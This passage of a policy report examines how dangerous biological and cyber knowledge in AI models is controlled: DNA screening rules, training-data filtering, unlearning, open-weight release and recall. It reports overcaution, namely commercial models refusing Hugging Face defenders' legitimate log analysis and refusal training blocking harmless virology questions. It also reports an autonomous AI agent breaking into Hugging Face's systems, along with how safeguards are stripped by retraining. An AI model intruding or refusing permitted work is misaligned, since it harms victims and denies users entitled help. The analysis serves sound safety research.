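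IBBIS is an international body, which helps, but Microsoft's scientists led the study and Microsoft pays for the system that controls access to the study's data. This arrangement is acceptable for one data set. If many companies and journals adopt it, the committee will need members from countries that depend on the research, and someone independent of both IBBIS and its funders should hear appeals.

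### Rules since 2025

Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard. That decision covered one paper and doesn't oblige other journals to do the same. The 2026 follow-up study also keeps its data at IBBIS, but it comes from largely the same researchers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January 2026, recommends stricter checks on users for riskier tools. It addresses funders, developers and the services that host the tools, but none of them are required to follow it.

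The binding rules concern DNA rather than publication. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers will have to use NIST-verified screening software, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Machines that print DNA in a laboratory will have to block any job that verified software hasn't approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

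The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. This is a large gap, because an attacker is unlikely to be using federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen every order anyway because they serve both federally funded and private customers, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported such a requirement in an open letter that FAI described in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, adds that US rules could spread abroad if foreign suppliers have to follow them to sell to American customers. The UK, the EU and New Zealand are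 working on their own rules.

Testing suppliers creates a disclosure problem, because customers and regulators want to know which companies screen badly, but attackers could use the same information. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants published information to stay vague enough that an attacker can't easily tell which supplier would let an order through. A public list of certified suppliers partly conflicts with that last goal, because an attacker could see which companies are missing and would probably try those first, even though some of them may screen well.

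None of these rules covers a dangerous finding that never reaches a journal. The board saw the H5N1 papers because editors recognised the risk and asked for a special review. A biologist can now post a preprint without such a review, and an AI model can give a new result to a customer in a private conversation. Alexanian wants AI developers to have a channel for warning DNA companies and other defenders before publishing. To use it, developers would first have to notice that their model had found something dangerous.

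## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights

A developer can try to build a model whose weights don't contain dangerous knowledge. This could help when the developer can't warn anyone about a dangerous answer because it hasn't noticed it, or can't supervise the model because it runs on someone else's computer. The approach is most attractive in biology, where other defences are slow.

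### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Suppose three models all fail to explain a step in making a pathogen. The first learned the step from its training data, but its developer later trained it to decline such questions. The second also learned the step, but its developer later used unlearning, which alters the weights to suppress the knowledge. The third never learned it because its developer used data filtering, which removes the relevant documents before training.

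Someone who sends questions to a model on a company's computers might not notice whether dangerous knowledge was removed or only suppressed, but someone who has the weights can. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, suppressing knowledge after training can only plausibly work if people have to use the model through an interface the developer monitors. Open-weight models have no such interface, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of them specifically to disable their safeguards.

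Private weights also let a developer reverse a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

An attacker can also try to teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks, but finding suitable material and training the model on it is harder than removing a refusal. The value of filtering depends largely on how much harder it is.

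### How filtering works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering. It uses WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about neighbouring topics, to avoid publishing a test of how to build a weapon. The answers are fairly harmless, but a model that knows them is more likely to know dangerous things too.

The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on these topics. A program then searched every training document and kept those with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total. In the full version of the filter, the remaining 8% or so go to a small classifier, which is slower than the word search. The researchers had trained it on almost 200,000 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. It estimates how likely a document is to contain hazardous material, and the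 program removes any document that scores above a threshold. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. For a third, they used the classifier only in the last stage of training, when the model got more specialised text. The word list flagged 9.36% of the documents in that stage, but the classifier removed only 4.96%, clearing almost half of those flagged. Filtering with the word list alone therefore removes a lot of harmless text.

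### What the filtered models knew

It is hard to test whether a model lacks knowledge, because a model can beat chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answers. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and they also made a version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did much worse than the unfiltered model, but slightly better than models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training.

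The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. That result is less reassuring for medicine, because the researchers' test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genomics, where a filter is most likely to remove something useful. They excluded those subjects because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions.

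The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless further training, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its own documents, quickly weakened the suppression in the comparison models but made no difference to the filtered ones.

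Ten thousand steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The training took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do 100 steps could easily do thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they were a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous material. The protection therefore depends on hazardous material staying scarce, and it would presumably do little against a government laboratory that can write its own.

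Casper said in a University of Oxford press release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." This overstates the result, since the models did learn something from the further training. They were also small, handled only text and were well behind the best open models of the time, so the study can't show how well filtering would work in a model hundreds of times larger.

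Besides filtering out hazardous knowledge, the researchers tried teaching the models false biology. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the biology-sounding text made the models better at guessing.

### When the answer is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, protected better than filtering in this test because it also interfered with the model's use of the summary. Combining the two gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained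 it and supplied the text.

In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered little when the material was easy to find, because a person could read it without the model. O'Brien (2026) no longer finds that convincing. He wrote in the autumn that he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in mid-2025, and that his paper may have been too optimistic about filtering. Although he knows how to program, he gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments. By the same reasoning, an agent given a dangerous paper could provide help that the paper alone can't, such as planning the work and solving problems.

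He concludes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. Developers would need a model that can't learn the dangerous material later or reason about it when someone supplies it, and he thinks nobody yet has the science to build one.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train a filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use material only for trusted users. This would let a vaccine researcher get a full answer. A jailbreak wouldn't give a member of the public the same answer, because the model itself hadn't been trained on the material, although they could still paste in a document of their own.

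### Other developers' results

Anthropic reported similar results from its filtering experiments in 2025, but OpenAI's researchers found that filtering didn't work well for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the outcome may depend on how a developer does the filtering, which is hard to check because developers often don't report how much they removed. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic within it. It does little to stop a model from being rude or from trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because explaining a laboratory method requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, while insulting someone requires no special knowledge.

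Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because attackers and ordinary programmers use many of the same skills. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model kept most of its ability and still did better than its predecessor.

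Part of the problem may have been timing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 had already learned from cyber-related data, leaving such data out of the later training would not have removed that knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Kimi and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, adds that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that the testers didn't need a jailbreak. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had said it aimed not to release open weights that extended the absolute frontier of cyber capability. It may have met that aim, because Mythos 5 had existed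 since June. But anyone can download Kimi, whereas Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning appeals to developers because they can apply it to a finished model. They usually choose one set of text for the model to forget and another for it to keep. They then adjust the weights until the model can no longer use the first set properly, while trying to leave its handling of the second unchanged.

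Training tends to make the smallest change that produces the right behaviour, so it is more likely to block a model's access to a fact than to remove the fact. Removal is a much larger change because the fact may be spread over many weights and tied up with harmless knowledge. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described the smaller kind of change as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. Further training can undo this change, and the model then recovers the knowledge from far fewer examples than it would need to learn it for the first time.

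A low score on a test straight after unlearning is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. Slow relearning is better evidence, which is why O'Brien and colleagues kept training their models after the first test.

### Marking knowledge instead of erasing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), of the South Korean company NAVER, take nearly the opposite approach in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the material it is supposed to withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, teaches a model hazardous answers but ties them to a special marker that ordinary users never get.

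The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers continue training a finished model on biology documents, with the marker immediately before each sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. In the version they tested most, the program rated 40.5% of the sentences as hazardous. In the second stage, they train the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker directly before the correct answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker, and several thousand ordinary examples. They never train the model to produce the marker. When the public uses the model, the company leaves the marker out and the model refuses hazardous questions.

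The results for their main model, Qwen2.5-14B, show the trade-off.

| Method | Correct on hazardous questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusal training blocked the most hazardous answers but also made the model refuse or fail many harmless questions. RMU came fairly close to Token Inoculation on this test, but the difference was clearer when the models had to write out their answers. Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, while RMU refused almost none and mostly gave wrong answers. Wrong answers can still contain useful details, and AI judges found potentially usable hazardous information in 13.8% of RMU's answers and 6.9% of Token Inoculation's.

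The method still blocks a lot of legitimate work. In the written test it refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48.2% for refusal training alone. The researchers ran that test only once per method.

To test their idea that knowledge makes refusals more precise, they also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the second stage were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs), so other things matter too, but the result is an argument against filtering a model whose weights stay private.

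Lee and colleagues assume that the company controls the weights and the marker, and they state that their method cannot handle an attacker who holds the weights. Openly releasing a model trained this way would give away dangerous knowledge that its developer had deliberately taught it. Their work is therefore not an argument against filtering open-weight models.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

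Some biological models take in and produce genetic sequences or protein structures instead of conversation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that such models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so their safety depends mostly on controls outside the model and on the data they are trained on.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. As a result, the model did poorly on tests that involved predicting the effects of changes in viruses that infect humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3, a protein model, also became noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins. Later work suggests that further training can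 restore some of the missing ability.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous data before it reaches developers or attackers. Their proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

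| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
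| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms |

BDL-0 data would stay completely open. Controls would get stricter at each level and could include identity checks, records of who used the data and limits on how much a person may download. For especially sensitive data, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing system, and only checked results could leave. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there. Results like those of the 2011 bird flu experiments would presumably fall into BDL-4.

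This would help filtering in particular. If attackers can't get the data they need to retrain a filtered model, its developer can release the weights with less worry. But the proposal covers newly created data, so the many viral sequences that are already public would stay available. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence. They acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models get much better at this.

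### What filtering costs

A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is little help to someone developing a vaccine against them. How much usefulness is lost depends on how much knowledge the model's developer removes. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes removing only a minute share of biomedical knowledge, the part most relevant to a catastrophe. Models could answer questions about a second, less dangerous set of knowledge for verified researchers, and about a third set for everyone. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8% of all documents, so filters could be much more precise.

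Bloomfield and colleagues include an exemption for outbreaks. This helps researchers who work with the data directly, but a model already trained without the data would still lack it. A developer could put the missing information in the prompt or train the model further, but either would take some time to set up.

A developer also has to choose what to filter before training begins, often before anyone knows which knowledge will prove dangerous. If scientists publish an alarming result a month after training starts, the filter may miss it. If the filter was badly designed, the developer may find out only at the end of an expensive training run. Lee and colleagues criticise filtering because redefining what is hazardous means retraining the model. Their own method has a milder form of this problem, since changing what the marker covers takes further training.

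A model trained on filtered data lacks the dangerous knowledge even after people have a defence. Filtering therefore suits biology better than software flaws, which defenders must understand before they can repair them.

Filters also miss some hazardous material. A list of English terms won't catch a diagram or a paper in another language. Suppose a filter catches 99% of 100,000 hazardous documents. A small model may learn little from the remaining 1,000, but a model that learns more from each document could learn a lot. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models therefore need more extensive filtering.

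Even a perfect filter might not keep dangerous knowledge out of a capable model. A reader of O'Brien's 2025 announcement objected that a model could work out such knowledge from ordinary science, and that preventing this would require removing either the science or the model's ability to reason. Another doubted that a truly intelligent model could know a lot of chemistry without figuring out explosives. The general worry has some support, since language models can combine facts scattered across their training data into conclusions that no single document contains.

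The objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. Someone who understands programming can often find a new flaw by reading the code, and an AI agent can test its guess immediately. Deducing how a change to a virus affects its spread between people is much harder because cells and bodies are so complicated, so researchers usually have to measure it. If a filter removes those measurements, a model can't easily replace them by reasoning. Nobody knows how long that will remain true, and tests of a filtered model with 6.9 billion weights can't settle it because the model is much too weak.

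## How knowledge spreads after release

Developers have to filter an open-weight model before releasing it because they can't control the copies afterwards. Other kinds of dangerous knowledge can also leak, but some spread much faster than others, and some are easier to retract.

### Answers, data, weights and skills

Text is the easiest form of answer to pass on because anyone can copy it, translate it or remember the main point. Doubt probably slows its spread more than any technical obstacle, since non-experts can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently. Deleting the text from a website hides it from casual readers but not from people who have already saved it. Deletion also achieves little if the model will write the answer again for the next person who asks.

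A data file, such as a set of genetic sequences or laboratory measurements, has to be exact, so people can't pass it on from memory. They also need suitable software and some training to use it. A recall can work if only a few known people have the file. IBBIS, for example, knows who received the restricted data from Microsoft's screening study and has their signed promises of secrecy. If the file reaches a public website, nobody can say who has it.

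Model weights are large files, and running them can take expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, which takes about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, which means many people who can download it can't use it. This obstacle shrinks with time, since models small enough for a home computer catch up with the best models within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

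Practical skill spreads slowest. People gain it through practice, often beside someone who already has it, and they can't send it to anyone. Nobody can delete it, but it fades without use. Governments can sometimes find the few people who have it and pay them to do other work, which is about as close as anyone can get to recalling a skill. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Japan, the EU and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

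### Why nobody can recall weights

A released model runs on its holder's computer without contacting the developer, who therefore can't switch it off or even count the copies. A licence can forbid misuse, but has little effect on people willing to break the law. Updates don't help much either, because someone who keeps a model for harmful purposes has no reason to replace it with a safer one, unlike a software owner who installs a patch for protection.

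Even a very successful recall would almost certainly leave some copies. If 100 people each have a copy, and each copy has a 90% chance of deletion, the chance that all 100 are deleted is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. On average ten copies would survive, and any one of them could be copied again. This assumes the deletions are independent. If 90 of the copies were on one website, a single decision could remove them all, and the chance of a complete recall would rise to about 31%, though it would be zero if even one person were determined to keep a copy.

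On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to download them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to remove. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within weeks programmers had a small version running on ordinary laptops. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

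The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how fast model weights spread. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm follows, because LLaMA was far less capable than today's models and nobody seems to have traced a serious attack to it.

In October 2022 hackers broke into NovelAI, and the company's image-generating model was soon circulating online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company identify who leaked a model, but it doesn't recover the copies.

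A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that answers that pass a model's safeguards can still improve another model's dangerous abilities.

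### How far open models trail closed ones

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secure, the public can get a similar ability when another developer releases an equally good open-weight model. Researchers estimate how long this takes by matching the open-weight model to a closed model that scored about the same and comparing their release dates.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into an index of general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cybersecurity skills and gives its results for July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and about as good overall as OpenAI's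 GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

| Estimate | Area | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

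These estimates may be somewhat too low. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. However, AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The lag also changes when a closed model makes a sudden jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 browser flaws, the best models built an exploit of the most serious kind for 20 on average, and Kimi K3 built none. Despite these gaps, Kimi K3.1 Pro came only about four months after Mythos 5 and did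 about as well in AISI's later tests.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is harder to estimate in biology. The most useful comparison is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, as a skilled attacker might. That version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on four tests by SecureBio. Since o3 had come out in April, SecureBio's tests suggest a lag of about four months, and OpenAI's suggest a longer one.

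The altered gpt-oss performed as well as other open models or slightly better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might add a little to what people could already do in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier much. They hadn't given the other models the same training, so even that small lead may be an overestimate. However, OpenAI had begun treating its ChatGPT Agent as a possible help to novices a month earlier. If open models lag by four to ten months in biology, they reached a similar level between late 2025 and the middle of 2026.

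Open-weight models refuse dangerous questions less often than closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions in its test, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all of them.

### How long a restriction stays useful

If an equally good open model arrives six months after a closed one, safeguards on the closed model keep its abilities from the public for about six months. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models therefore offer little practical security. This is true of abilities that a permissive open model already has, but closed models have usually improved by then, and their safeguards cover the newer abilities too. Safeguards therefore keep delaying public access to the newest abilities, which is valuable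 if defenders use the time.

Commey puts the race between them and their adversaries into a formula. Suppose defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate of m per year, adversaries get a substitute at a rate of a per year, and the developer waits T years before releasing the model. The chance that defenders finish first is:

m/(m + a) × (1 - exp(-(m + a)T))

Suppose adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute for the model (a = 2) and the developer waits six months before releasing it (T = 0.5). Defenders who need three months on average then have a 63% chance of finishing first, and those who need a year have a 26% chance. Never releasing the model would raise these chances only to 67% and 33%, because adversaries would eventually find a substitute. Helping defenders work faster therefore improves their chances far more than delaying release longer.

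In biology, even a defence developed as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines takes longer than most of these lags. A restriction on one company's model can't stay effective until a vaccine is ready unless other developers also leave the knowledge out of their open models. Controls on laboratory materials can stay effective longer because they don't depend on which model someone used.

### From a leaked answer to a weapon

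To use a leaked answer about a pathogen, someone would have to find it, judge whether it is correct, adapt it to their own circumstances, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. In an invented example where each step has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a good model raised the chance to 90% for each of the first three steps, the total would be about 18%, nearly six times as high. Even if the model made those three steps certain, the total would be only 25%, because the last two would stay at 50% each.

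This kind of calculation can understate the danger from real attackers, because they can retry a failed step. It also does not show how much a model helps with the laboratory work, where tacit knowledge matters most.

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In the 1980s it set up production of an anthrax weapon at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant received written procedures and people who had worked on anthrax elsewhere, but it took years to succeed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the skill needed for such work belongs largely to teams and is hard to transfer in documents.

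Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. In one attack it sprayed a vaccine strain of anthrax that was practically harmless to people. But its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 with sarin, a chemical weapon, killed 13 people and injured thousands, even though its plant for making sarin in bulk never worked properly.

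Both cases show that instructions and money aren't enough, but Aum's gives more reason to worry about what AI might change. The Soviet plant had experts and still struggled. Some of Aum's failures were mistakes that a good adviser could have pointed out, but the sect could not ask outside experts without risking exposure. An AI model running on the group's own computer could have advised it in secret.

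### Whether AI troubleshooting weakens the skill barrier

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that virology used to be relatively safe from misuse because gaining tacit skills required years of training and permission to handle pathogens. AI models now do very well on written tests of those skills. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the Virology Capabilities Test to an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

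This is good evidence that models can diagnose a failed experiment from a description. But a person still has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice skillfully. In the 2025 trial, access to models did not significantly raise the number of novices who completed the core tasks. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) also describes the gap between what AI can compute and what it can do in a laboratory as a significant constraint.

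Troubleshooting probably lowers the skill barrier without removing it, and helps people who already have some training the most. SecureBio's specialists reached a similar view of GPT-5.5. They thought it would be of limited help to novices because it tended to give concepts but withhold practical details, while experienced people might still use it to plan research and find bottlenecks.

Automation could weaken the barrier further. A SecureBio researcher said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the group had confirmed in a real laboratory that AI-written protocols worked. GovAI expects that models may eventually run laboratory equipment and learn from the results. An attacker who could hire or hijack such a laboratory would need much less skill, so its operators would have to check what their customers were making.

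### Barriers that remain after a leak

Someone who runs a model at home can find, check and adapt an answer without anybody watching. The best remaining opportunities to stop an attack come when the person has to buy something or act in the physical world.

DNA manufacturers can screen orders regardless of whether the customer found the sequence in a library or got it from a leaked model. Their screening needs regular repairs, and a model that helped people evade it would weaken one of the few barriers left after the knowledge has spread. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents' biological skills, therefore recommends that every model have safeguards against helping with evasion, but says verified researchers could have access to less dangerous abilities.

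Suppliers of pathogens and specialised equipment can also check who a customer is and whether the order fits their work. Orders placed with different suppliers may each look harmless but together form a suspicious pattern, so these checks work better if suppliers can report concerns to someone who sees the reports from all of them. The checks are weakest against a scientist whose job already provides the materials.

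Police and public health agencies can act later still. On 1 January 1995, a Japanese newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound. The sect then destroyed most of its stock, and the sarin it used in the subway was a hurried, impure batch. The discovery therefore probably saved lives, even though police did not raid the compound until two days after the attack. After a biological attack, disease monitoring can detect the outbreak early enough for hospitals to isolate patients.

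### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights have good arguments. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study a model's inner workings, which they often can't do through a company's website. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that more people, including regulators and researchers with little money, can look for serious safety flaws. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own computers, and no company can withdraw a model they depend on.

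A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave supporters of openly released models a practical example in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent got into some of the company's systems, and OpenAI's investigation later identified one of its own internal research models as mainly responsible. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the records private.

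Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that defences which stop one attack can be reused against millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The incident shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but a closed model with vetted access might have worked too if Hugging Face had arranged that access beforehand. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having an open model ready as a backup.

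More generally, a restriction gives adversaries an advantage if they can get substitutes faster than defenders can. At Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries need about 13 months on average to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders about 17. After a year of restriction, 39% of those adversaries and 50% of those defenders would still lack one, so an open release at that point would give new access to a larger share of the defenders. But it would also give access to almost all the casual attackers, who have few other means of access. Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey found that different plausible values favour different policies.

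The main reply is that an open release is irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". A developer that waits too long deprives users of the model's benefits in the meantime but can still release it later, whereas releasing too early is a mistake it can't correct. Testing doesn't remove this problem. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted in Zhang's (2026) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warned that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

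Supporters of open release can answer that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model anyway. This argument is strong when a model merely matches existing open ones, as gpt-oss roughly did, but much weaker when a model would be clearly ahead of them, because its release would give everyone the more advanced capabilities without a lag.

Developers can offer a model through their own servers first and publish the weights later, which lets them watch for misuse while they can still withdraw it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but waited only eleven days. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2. Eleven days may be enough to notice an obvious jailbreak, but not to patch the flaws that a new model can find.

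The fact that a release cannot be undone matters more for models that can help with pathogens than for models that can help with software flaws, because no patch will make knowledge about pathogens harmless and far fewer people need it for defence. It would therefore be reasonable to demand much stronger evidence of safety before releasing models with advanced biological abilities, while continuing to release models without them.

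## What governments can order

A developer can adopt strict standards for releasing its models, but only a government can impose them on every developer. US law is strictest about nuclear weapons, where a fact can be secret even if a private person worked it out. The government's powers over biology and software are narrower, and in June 2026 it resorted to export controls to restrict a commercial AI model.

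### Secret from the start

Most American state secrets are created when an official classifies information. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a private laboratory uses its own money to find a way to make a virus more dangerous, officials generally can't classify the result.

Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called restricted data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Such data are secret from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, until the government declassifies them. A person who passes them on with reason to believe that the data will harm the United States or help another country can get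 up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person intends that result.

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written it using unclassified books, interviews and visits to weapons plants. On 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would only delay it, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war.

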